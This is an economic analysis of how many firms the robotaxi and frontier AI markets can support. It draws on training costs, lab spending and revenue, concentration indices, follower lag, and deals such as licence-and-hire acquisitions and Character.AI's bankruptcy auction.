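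Part of the investors' case is that driving systems have become cheaper to build. In an older system, one program identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path using rules written by engineers, usually with the help of a detailed map of every street. Wayve and Waabi rely much more on a large neural network, trained on recorded and simulated driving to turn sensor data into good driving decisions. If this works, a developer needs fewer engineers to write rules for rare situations and can enter a new city without first mapping it in as much detail. It can also fit the same software to many carmakers' vehicles, which makes licensing attractive.

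In the free-entry formula, cutting the fixed cost to a quarter would raise the number of firms a market can support from nine to 19. But learning reduces the cost of a system that drives well most of the time, and the expensive part has been getting to where a company is willing to remove the human driver. A learned network may even be harder to check than written rules, because engineers can't read why it braked. Waymo can also train large networks, and it has far more driverless mileage to learn from. If every firm's costs fall together and each spends the savings on a better system, Sutton's argument applies and the number of firms need not rise.

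So far the ranking of robotaxi firms gives the claim little support. In June 2026, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reported on an index by the research firm Autnmy AI that gives 70% of its weight to driverless operation, scale and revenue. Waymo came first, followed by the Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide. Tesla, the only one of the five whose service depends on a learned system running mainly on cameras, came fifth. The index uses a proprietary algorithm and only public information, so the exact order is less reliable than the gap between the top and the rest.

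### Who carries the passengers

The companies publish different things, so a direct comparison is only possible in places.

| Developer | Rides | Fleet | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | More than 500,000 a week (November 2026) | About 4,000 | 14 American cities |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 3.4 million driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, with a peak above 300,000 a week | No recent total | 30 cities, including test sites (October 2026) |
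| Tesla | No published total | 69 registered in Texas (June 2026) | Austin, Houston and Dallas without a driver |
| Zoox | Free in San Francisco (September 2026) | About 100 | San Francisco and Las Vegas |

Pony.ai and WeRide rank just behind Baidu in the index because of their growth outside the United States. According to Axios, all three Chinese firms are deploying paid services in Europe, Asia and the Middle East through platforms such as Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab.

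The US robotaxi market scores roughly 9,100 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), based on 3,500 cars at Waymo in June 2026, 69 at Tesla in Texas and about 100 at Zoox. The index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Tesla's fleet was growing quickly, from 42 registered cars to 69 in two weeks, but even with 700 cars at Tesla, 4,000 at Waymo and no change at Zoox, the score would be about 7,200. Fleet counts probably understate Waymo's share of paid rides, since Zoox's rides in San Francisco were free.

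Waymo's growth may have slowed. The company reported "more than 500,000" trips a week both in June, when it had 3,500 cars in 11 cities, and in November, when it had about 4,000 in 14. This is only weak evidence, because "more than 500,000" could cover a good deal of growth.

Baidu was once much closer, with a peak of over 300,000 weekly rides in the last quarter of 2025, when it reported that total rides had more than tripled in a year. On the evening of 31 March 2026, a cloud system failure stranded its cars in the middle of roads in Wuhan. One passenger said he had to call customer service more than 20 times to get an answer, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report. Baidu suspended service across the city the next day and resumed it in three districts about four months later.

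The damage is visible in Baidu's ride totals. Baidu had given more than 20 million rides by February 2026 and more than 23 million by August, when Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) appeared. It therefore added about three million rides in half a year, compared with 3.4 million in the quarter before. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported that the Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed them in July. Baidu's failure thus also caused a pause for its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide.

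By autumn Baidu was recovering. According to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), its cars covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, and its driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by around 170% from the previous quarter. But Waymo drove about 54 million kilometres (33.3 million miles) in California alone over the same months, over 50% farther than Baidu did in all its cities.

### How far the shakeout has reversed

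The trend differs by country and by whether one counts developers or services. In the United States, the fall in the number of developers has not reversed. California's permit list was shorter in October 2026 than at any point since its peak, and the money raised that year went overwhelmingly to the leader. But the number of firms that carry passengers without a driver has grown. In the summer of 2023, Waymo and Cruise ran the driverless services in San Francisco. Cruise has since gone, while Zoox and Tesla have started small services. Neither Zoox nor Tesla needed outside investors to do this, so their arrival is weak evidence that entry has become affordable for others.

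Three of the world's top five autonomous-vehicle developers are Chinese, and none of the three has left the field. The California list can give a different impression because Chinese firms reduced their work there while expanding at home and abroad. An index of the leaders does not show how many smaller Chinese developers gave up. Events in 2026 showed that the Chinese government can halt the whole field at once, so a developer's survival depends on the worst failure of any firm as well as on money.

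Entry is easiest to see in Britain. Baidu began testing on London's roads with Uber and Lyft (Baidu, 2026), Wayve has an arrangement with Uber, and Waymo is preparing its own service there. In Dubai, Baidu now runs driverless paid rides through its own app and Uber's, and it doubled its fleet there in the third quarter. These markets opened after the American shakeout, and the firms entering them survived the earlier competition and bring systems they have already paid for. Adding a city costs such a firm much less than starting from nothing, so several developers may compete in each city even if only a handful exist worldwide.

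From January 2028, Uber can offer other developers' cars alongside Waymo's in Austin and Atlanta, through the same app and to the same customers. If Uber finds developers ready to operate there without a driver, its money will have preserved real competitors to Waymo. Otherwise, the partnerships will have kept companies alive without closing the gap.

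## How many frontier AI developers there are, and what they spend

### The price of one training run

Most predictions that only a few AI developers will survive start from the cost of training one large model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. If the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and only the best-funded organisations could pay for them.

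The study covered 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by computation when they were released. It estimated what the chips, servers and networking for each model had cost, then calculated the cost of the training run as the value this equipment lost during the run, plus electricity. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train. Using cloud rental prices instead gives figures about twice as high on average. The equipment for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, broadly in line with tmychow's estimate.

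Since then, costs have grown more slowly than the trend. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026, that cost had reached roughly ten times GPT-4's, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it 18 times. Six months before the projected date, it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though the estimates are very uncertain.

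One reason is that developers found other uses for their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less computation than that of the earlier GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total spending on research computing still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final run comes after many smaller experiments, the creation of synthetic data and the training of models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai (Zhipu) and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs.

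*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run at $340 million. Several dozen companies could pay that once, but far fewer could pay for the $5 billion a year in spending that accompanied it, so the cost of a run understates how hard it is to stay at the frontier.

### What each developer spends

OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This money pays for answering customers' questions as well as for research.

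| Developer | What the money covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | All capital spending | 2026, planned | About $180 billion |
| OpenAI | All computing | 2026, planned | About $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Computing and infrastructure | July–September 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |
| Z.ai | Research computing only | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million |
| MiniMax | Research computing only | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million |

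The Alphabet figure comes from The Information's *Nvidia and Its AI Customers See Rays of Light After Server Challenges*, and it isn't comparable with the others. Much of what Alphabet builds serves cloud customers, including Anthropic, which has promised to buy about $121 billion of Google's cloud services. Adding Alphabet's spending to Anthropic's would count the same chips twice.

Meta's spending on its models is hard to separate from its spending on everything else it builds. According to the OECD, the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives nearly $700 billion for the large cloud firms. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) measured $156.1 billion for the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. SpaceX has built data centres quickly,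 and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's deals to rent computing power from SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number for 2027, according to Epoch AI. Ten more gigawatts would cost about $380 billion to build, more than seven times OpenAI's annualised revenue in autumn 2026. OpenAI can avoid that construction cost by renting data centres that other companies build, but it then has to commit to paying the rent.

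Such commitments now exceed any in the self-driving industry. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in its amended share-listing document of November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although the contracts run for up to two decades and Anthropic expects to keep growing.

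### Revenue against spending

Goldstein and Salib base their case against natural monopoly on the ratio of cost to revenue. The 2026 accounts allow a better estimate of that ratio than Goldstein and Salib had. The table includes Cruise because GM published Cruise's results.

| Developer | Period | Revenue | Spending | Spending per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 2023 | $0.1 billion | $3.6 billion | $35 |
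| OpenAI | 2025 | $13 billion | $34 billion | $2.60 |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $20.9 billion | $2.10 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | $2.20 |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $1.03 |

The OpenAI figures for 2025 come from The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development. The later revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and the $10.9 billion operating loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 figures are the company's projections from December 2025, as summarised by Epoch AI.

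The labs are less comparable than the table suggests. Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners in revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). This raises both Anthropic's revenue and its costs, which pushes its ratio towards $1. OpenAI's loss also matches its adjusted margin of −109%, so the loss figure probably leaves out items such as stock pay. Anthropic's margin on its own adjusted basis was +15%, far higher than OpenAI's even though the two firms sell similar products.

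In 2025 Anthropic took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion running its models for customers. That left $1.8 billion, before salaries, towards the $4.1 billion it spent on research computing. OpenAI was in a similar position. Epoch AI (2026) estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, and spent $4 billion running its models. The remaining $2 billion, before other operating costs, was about a quarter of five months' research and development spending at the 2025 rate.

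In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all its costs, including research, and left an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, after paying $5.0 billion for computing power at short notice and recording a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue rose 47% over the quarter. Costs, excluding the donations and stock pay, rose by about 54%. Goldstein and Salib claim that a frontier lab loses money because it chooses to invest. That now looks right for Anthropic, but OpenAI has not yet shown that it is true of its own losses.

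Revenue has also grown faster than costs. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that the two labs' combined annualised revenue rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI told investors in October that its own annualised revenue was $20 billion lower than it had said a month earlier, but the $27 billion that the two labs reported for the third quarter still works out at $108 billion a year. If a market with room for exactly four firms grows 4.7 times, as this one did in 2025, the free-entry formula gives room for a fifth if the fixed cost triples, but not if it quadruples.

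That calculation treats costs and revenue as independent, but labs raise their spending because revenue is rising, as Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts. In that theory, a larger market does not bring more firms. Most of the revenue has also gone to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as those two do, according to Epoch AI.

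### Why the counts clash

The counts of developers measure different things.

| Number | Who qualifies | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 3½ | Firms at the very frontier of capability | Goldstein and Salib, 2026 |
| 5 | Leading labs, in a comparison of computing power | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| 6 or more | Frontier developers there may "eventually" be | Big Technology, July 2026 |
| 8 | Firms whose model is the best available at its price | OECD, April 2026 |
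| 47 | Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | OECD, April 2026 |
| 85 | Creators of models | Demirer, December 2025 |

The OECD's count of 47 developers is up from nine in January 2024, and the number of models it tracks rose from 22 to 453 over the same period. Its count of eight firms, up from two about three years earlier, is more informative. For that count, the OECD draws a curve of the best performance a customer can buy at each price and includes the firms with a model on it. A cheap, modest model can qualify, so the eight are not all close to the top in capability. A firm usually stays on the curve for only a few months.

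The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, because entry is expensive and a few large companies control the chips, cloud services and data that developers need. Forty small entrants barely reduce concentration in a market where two or three firms take most of the money, which the HHI reflects.

Du calculates that the HHI for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This is equivalent to going from about 2.2 firms of equal size to about 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The four largest firms still held 81% of the market, down from roughly 95%.

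Du's paper calls this market "moderately concentrated" because it uses a cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration. The American merger guidelines of 2023 lowered that cut-off to 1,800, so a market at 2,086 is highly concentrated. Concentration has still fallen in Du's data.

The HHI is higher than 2,086 when calculated from revenue. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. If the six Chinese firms together earned another 10% of that total, split equally, the HHI would be about 4,400. This leaves out Google, which is too large to ignore, but the HHI would still be about 3,100 if Google earned as much from its models as OpenAI did. Anthropic's way of counting partner sales pushes both results up somewhat.

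Chinese developers appear to lead in usage but earn only a small share of revenue. At one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies made all of the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many models through one interface, according to Fortune (2026). OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and switch easily, so its rankings overstate the position of cheap models. Among American businesses that buy AI through the payments company Ramp, 6.1% paid for a platform that serves open models in July, up from 4.5% in January, Fortune (2026) reported, while OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated business spending.

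Counts of three and a half frontier developers and of six or more differ partly because they disagree about how close to the leaders a developer must be to count. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* raised the number after Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released new models within eight days in July 2026. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 competed with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on coding tests at less than half the price, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. Goldstein and Salib would have called Meta a follower and SpaceX's lab half a leader.

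Big Technology expects competition among six or more developers to cut their profit margins sharply. The number of developers may then fall, because each would have less money to cover its fixed costs. Price cuts and discounts have already taken about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which still grew by $5.4 billion.

### How far behind the followers are

BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported in August 2026 that an Epoch AI comparison put Chinese models about seven months behind the leading American ones. That October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* listed a finding that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier's score from half a year earlier. Both comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the lag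 if the leaders are holding back stronger ones.

The lag is also relevant to the research loop that worries Korinek and Vipra. In its filing, Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing as making such self-improvement the core of the business plan. The lags measured in August and October 2026 show no sign that the leaders are pulling away, but the two figures are only two months apart and measure different things, so they can't show a trend.

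Under the cost trends that Goldstein and Salib cite, a developer seven months behind the leader would spend about 30% as much as the leader does at that point. Actual followers spend far less. OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost 23 times as much as Z.ai's and 35 times as much as MiniMax's over roughly similar periods. Part of the difference may reflect larger capability gaps at the time and OpenAI's wider range of products. The rest comes from several sources of savings, and the evidence for them varies.

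If a leading developer uses nine tenths of its research computing to find out which ideas work, a follower that learns the answer from papers, departing staff or the model's behaviour can skip most of that search. Such a follower would use a larger share of its research computing on final runs, and Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in the companies' accounts. MiniMax fits, at 22.6%, but Z.ai's share is 12.3%, close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, although that adjustment goes too far because it removes them from final runs but not from total research computing. With only three companies and wide margins of error, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

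Followers can also train on answers from the leader's models, a method called distillation. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot had. Distillation gives a follower worked examples that would be expensive to produce, and the leader pays for much of the computation unless it notices and blocks the follower's accounts.

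Better design saves money too. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each word fragment it processes. Du attributes the 63-fold cost gap between V3, at $5.4 million, and GPT-4.5 to designs like this. V3 used 1/115 as much computation as GPT-4.5, although by Du's numbers DeepSeek paid more per calculation than OpenAI did. But GPT-4.5 was also much bigger and more capable, so the gap overstates the savings from design alone.

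American export controls on advanced chips have not closed this route. In July 2026 Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips.

Followers struggle to earn money. Du estimates that prices halve about every 13 months for cheap models and about every 19 months for mid-range ones, while flagship prices show no steady decline. Customers have kept paying for the best model, at least for a while. When OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, cost $15 per million tokens (word fragments), DeepSeek released a competitor at $0.55. BOFIT describes the profitability of China's AI industry as weak, because firms that give their models away have yet to find the income they are relying on. Such firms can still raise money, and both MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong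 in January 2026.

### Self-driving and AI side by side

AI developers earn revenue much sooner relative to their spending than autonomous-vehicle developers do, which points towards more survivors. Cruise spent $35 for each dollar of revenue in 2023, while the worst figure for a leading AI lab in the table above is $2.60. Waymo's revenue is probably small next to its funding as well. If its average fare were $20, then 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $520 million a year, and the $16 billion it raised in early 2026 would be about 31 times that. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total, roughly twice its annualised revenue, and Mowshowitz estimates that it still had $131 billion of that. Its business had therefore used up about $10 billion of investors' money, about what GM put into Cruise before giving up on it.

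The sums needed to stay in the AI race are much larger, though, which is a reason to expect more exits. Waymo's $16 billion would pay for about four months of OpenAI's computing in 2026. Few parent companies or investors could supply that much repeatedly, but so far AI developers have found willing backers. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centres when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it from before revenue took off. Argo AI, by contrast, could not find new investors in 2022. Epoch AI concluded that lack of finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in computing. But it also found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the end of 2026, after which the boom would depend more on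 lenders.

Robotaxi firms compete city by city. Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 14 cities, and each new city needs vehicles, depots, local staff and often a regulator's consent. A firm that trails Waymo in Phoenix can still be first in Dubai, as Baidu's progress there suggests. An AI lab can sell a new model across most of the world on the day it comes out, and business customers can often switch to it quickly. The lab spreads its fixed costs over a far larger market, which makes room for more firms, but it also competes with every other lab everywhere. A weak lab has no local market to fall back on, though a national one may serve if politics keeps foreign labs out. While demand grows this fast, the size of the market probably matters more than the wider competition. Once growth slows and labs have to take customers from one another, the weaker ones could fail quickly because they have no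 protected market.

Software can be copied for free, but each answer from an AI model uses chips, much as each taxi ride needs a car, so AI is a little more like the taxi business than it seems. The Epoch Brief cites an estimate that the world's capacity to serve AI models is growing three to four times a year while demand grows about ten times. Anthropic's $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing is consistent with this. A leader that runs out of capacity cannot take the whole market, however good its model is, because the customers it turns away go to the next firm. Goldstein and Salib made the same point about the ping-pong ball factory. A shortage therefore keeps more developers in business, and the number could fall when the new data centres open.

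Independent labs also depend on their rivals for computing power. Anthropic rents its computing power mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and warned in its filing that they "could prioritize their own compute needs". Robotaxi developers that buy cars, by contrast, can choose among many makers, few of which are still trying to build their own robotaxi business. The labs' dependence on rivals favours AI developers that own data centres, and it would hurt the independents most in a shortage of computing power, when their services are also easiest to sell.

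The largest difference between the two industries is how quickly rivals can copy the leader. An AI follower trails the leader by six or seven months, but in self-driving the lag is years. Waymo was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix in 2020, and Zoox was still giving free rides in San Francisco in September 2026. Rivals cannot learn much by riding in a Waymo, and even knowing that driverless cars are possible, they still need to drive the test miles and get regulators' approval. A robotaxi firm also cannot sell a slightly worse system, as an AI developer can, so many more AI developers than robotaxi developers will probably last, though most of them behind the frontier.

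Follower labs depend on copying the leaders to survive. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes a meeting in San Francisco where researchers worried that talent, computing power and data were becoming concentrated in a few closed labs. If leading labs published less, blocked distillation and restricted their strongest models to selected customers, followers would have to pay for more of the research themselves, and their costs would move towards the leaders'.

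AI labs' contracts for computing power could also make exits more sudden. Ford still generated plenty of cash in the quarter when it closed Argo and took a write-down, but a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power cannot cut its costs as fast as its sales might fall. The commitments look affordable while revenue keeps doubling, and Anthropic says its long-term contracts cost much less than short-term ones. If revenue stalled, a lab could go from profitable to insolvent in a few quarters, without the years of subsidy that kept Cruise operating.

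## Deals that remove or sustain frontier AI developers

Most AI developers that stopped training large models did so through a deal with a bigger company, and few did so by running out of money. Other deals have sustained labs that could not have paid for their own data centres.

The table lists developers that stopped frontier training, gave up their independence or turned to another company's models. The sums for the 2024 deals come from Siegler's *About Those "Hackquisitions"*, a commentary on such deals. The Windsurf figure comes from *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, and the value of xAI comes from Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

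| Date | Developer | Other company | Form | Sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Inflection | Microsoft | Licence-and-hire | $650 million | Its team built Microsoft's consumer chatbot |
| June 2024 | Adept | Amazon | Licence-and-hire | $330 million | Its co-founders joined an Amazon lab |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Google | Licence-and-hire | $2.7 billion | It turned to adapting existing models |
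| January 2025 | 01.AI | None | Change of plan | – | It stopped training the largest models |
| July 2025 | Windsurf | Google | Licence-and-hire | $2.4 billion | Cognition, another start-up, took over the rest |
| January 2026 | Apple | Google | Supply contract | Not public | Apple builds on Google's Gemini models |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX | Merger | xAI valued at $250 billion | It still trains Grok, now inside SpaceX |

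Few of these firms had been at the frontier. Only xAI was among the firms that Goldstein and Salib place at or near the very frontier, and it has not stopped developing models. Of the others, Inflection came closest. In the month of its deal, it announced a model that it said nearly matched GPT-4. Character.AI trained models for its own chat service, Windsurf made a programming tool, and Apple had never had a leading model. So far the deals have removed possible challengers but none of the leaders.

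Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, said in January 2025 that his company would leave the largest models to richer firms and work on smaller ones. Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, narrowed its work to medicine the same year. Both belonged to a group of six start-ups that the Chinese press nicknamed the AI tigers. Three others from that group, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, are among the ten labs listed in *The Warring States Period*.

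The self-driving exits suggested a pattern in which companies with other businesses stop developing a technology they can buy, and Apple fits it. Apple needs a good assistant on its phones more than it needs to own the best model.

xAI's case was different because Elon Musk controlled both sides. Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* reported that investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and that some executives could take $75.46 in cash instead, which implies a SpaceX price of about $527 a share. xAI had itself bought Musk's social network, X, for $33 billion in shares in March 2025, according to Fortune (2026). *xAI Blasts Off* gives richer financing for research as the main benefit, since SpaceX hoped to raise roughly $50 billion by selling shares to the public. The merger probably helped to keep xAI in the race, and five months later SpaceX released Grok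 4.5. But the lab now depends on a parent that has rockets and satellites to pay for as well, much as Cruise depended on GM.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The buyer first offers jobs to the people it wants, usually the founders and the researchers who train the models. It then pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which the start-up can still use and license to others. The fee is often far higher than the licence alone could justify, because it also has to satisfy the start-up's investors. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) reported that Character.AI's investors sold their shares as part of the deal. After such a deal, the start-up appoints a new chief executive and carries on with fewer staff and a cheaper plan.

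When a company hires a startup's leaders, everyone with the power to stop the deal usually gains from it, but the staff who stay behind have no such power. After OpenAI's $3 billion bid for Windsurf collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and the remaining employees apparently stood to get nothing until Cognition bought the company.

The form of a deal matters because American merger law requires companies to notify the competition agencies before a large purchase of shares or assets and then wait, usually 30 days, or months if the agencies ask for more information. In 2024 the threshold was $119.5 million, well below the price of any of that year's deals in the table. An exclusive licence can count as such a purchase, but hiring people does not, and neither does a non-exclusive licence, because the seller keeps the technology. A buyer that only hires staff and takes a non-exclusive licence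 can therefore close the deal almost at once.

The agencies can still investigate afterwards. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reports that regulators were already looking at the Microsoft and Amazon deals when Google made its own. But a late investigation can achieve little, because a court cannot order researchers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory it should not have bought.

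Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did review one of these deals. In September 2024 it decided that merger rules applied because Microsoft had in effect acquired part of a business by hiring Inflection's core team and licensing its technology. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. This suggests stricter notification rules would not have saved many of these start-ups. A lab usually considers such a deal when it can no longer afford to compete, and by then there is little competition for a regulator to protect. Siegler thought Inflection would have needed billions more to compete effectively.

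The buyers have had trouble keeping the people they paid for. By Siegler's count, four of Adept's five co-founders had left Amazon within about two years, and Microsoft had moved Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, off its consumer chatbot. This weakens the idea that the deals keep talent in a few companies, although people who leave one large company often join another.

Meta may have gained the most. It paid nearly $15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to rebuild its AI work. Siegler considered the new group's first models good but not yet at the frontier. A month or so later, Big Technology raised its count of frontier developers, partly because of Meta's next model. The deal greatly weakened Scale, but Scale was never a frontier developer, so the deal may have increased the number of frontier developers by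 one.

### Character.AI from licence to auction

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded it after leaving Google, and in 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

In August 2024 both founders of Character.AI returned to Google with about 30 of the startup's 130 employees, mostly people who trained models or worked on voice. Character.AI's general counsel became interim chief executive. According to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*, the company said it would put more resources into post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training, and might use other developers' models. A count of developers that train large models from scratch should probably exclude Character.AI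 from August 2024, more than two years before it went bankrupt.

Families sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and to other psychological harm. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the cases, with no admission of liability in the filings (Fortune, 2026). In June, after 22 months at Google, Shazeer left for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026). In September, Character.AI lost its leaders for the second time when Disney hired its new chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who took many of his technical staff with him, according to Siegler's *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Spyglass, 2026).

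On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had agreed to be the "stalking horse", a bidder whose early offer sets the minimum for an auction. The court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

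Character.ai named the winners of its bankruptcy auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the platform, the brand and the AI models, and says it will keep the service running. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims. Both sales still need court approval, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million, so the whole bid comes to about $1.50 per account. Together, the two sales would bring in about 2% of what Google paid in 2024.

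Explanations for the collapse differ. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Anand's successor blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. The court filings also cite high development costs, and Koebler reports that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. Spyglass argues that Google gutted the company by taking its best people, but accepts that some of the harm to users came before the deal.

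All of these can be true, and it is unclear from this case how long Character.AI would have lasted with its founders. The $2.7 billion paid for the lab's people and technology did not preserve the lab. The auction also shows that a model is worth little a couple of years after its developer stops competing.

### How cloud companies keep independent labs going

A cloud partnership leaves the lab's team in place. The cloud company invests in the lab, and the lab spends much of the money on the cloud company's servers. Suppose the cloud company invests $10 billion and the lab spends $8 billion of it on cloud services that cost the investor $4 billion to provide. The investor gets $10 billion worth of shares for a net $6 billion in cash, while an ordinary investor would spend the full $10 billion. The cloud company can also report $8 billion in sales.

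Cloud companies can therefore back a lab at a price that other investors would refuse, which keeps more labs competing than the stock market alone would. They also take on more risk, because if the lab fails, its backer loses a large customer and the value of its shares in the lab at the same time.

Under an early agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI got computing power at a fraction of the usual cost and in return committed billions of dollars to Microsoft's cloud, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. In the spring of 2025, Microsoft was due 20% of OpenAI's revenue and a share of its future profits up to $92 billion. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property, and other companies could build on OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's cloud. On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion, a 20% share would come to $2.6 billion,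 which would otherwise have helped pay for its next model.

OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft loosened as OpenAI grew. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI and give up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, while OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Four months later, Amazon invested in OpenAI too. By 2026 OpenAI no longer depended on a single backer, as it had when it was small, and could use competition among several to negotiate better terms.

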